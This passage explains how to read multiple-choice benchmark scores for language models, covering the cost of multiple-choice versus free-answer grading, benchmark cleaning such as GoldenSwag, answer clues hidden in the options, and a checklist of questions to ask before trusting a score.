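Multiple-choice tests have less of a cost advantage over free-answer tests than they used to. Reading one letter's probability takes very little compute, but most chat models now write out their working. Chandak and colleagues found that 17 models wrote longer replies when they saw the options, often because they solved the problem first and then checked each option. Using a second model to grade free answers cost no more in total than multiple choice, and sometimes less.

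Evaluators can also fix flaws in a multiple-choice test. For their English benchmark, Lelièvre and colleagues started with 377 questions and removed 217 that all ten trial models answered correctly. They made the options similar in length, checked that no question gave away its answer, and spread the right answers evenly over the four positions. The trial models ranked in the same order on the reduced set as on the full one.

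Clues in the options are harder to remove. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, designed partly to make guessing without the question harder. Models prompted with only the options do score lower on it than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model to look for clues, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The cleaning removed the obvious clues but left others that a trained model could find.

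### What to check before trusting a score

A published score is easier to interpret if the report on it answers these questions:

- Did every model use the same format? If a small base model scores near chance by letter, look for its text score before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.
- How many replies had no readable letter, and what did the evaluator do with them? A short limit on reasoning is a warning sign.
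- Can the model give the right letter when the prompt states the answer? The labels and layout should be the same as in the real test.
- How well can a model do with the options alone? That figure is often a better baseline than random guessing.
- How much does the score change with the order of the options, the labels and the punctuation? A lead smaller than that change may disappear in another format.
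- Had the models practised the format, or seen the questions, to a similar extent? If not, a difference between them may have little to do with the subject.
- What does the model score without options, on questions that have one clear answer? If people will use it to answer questions in its own words, this is the most relevant number.
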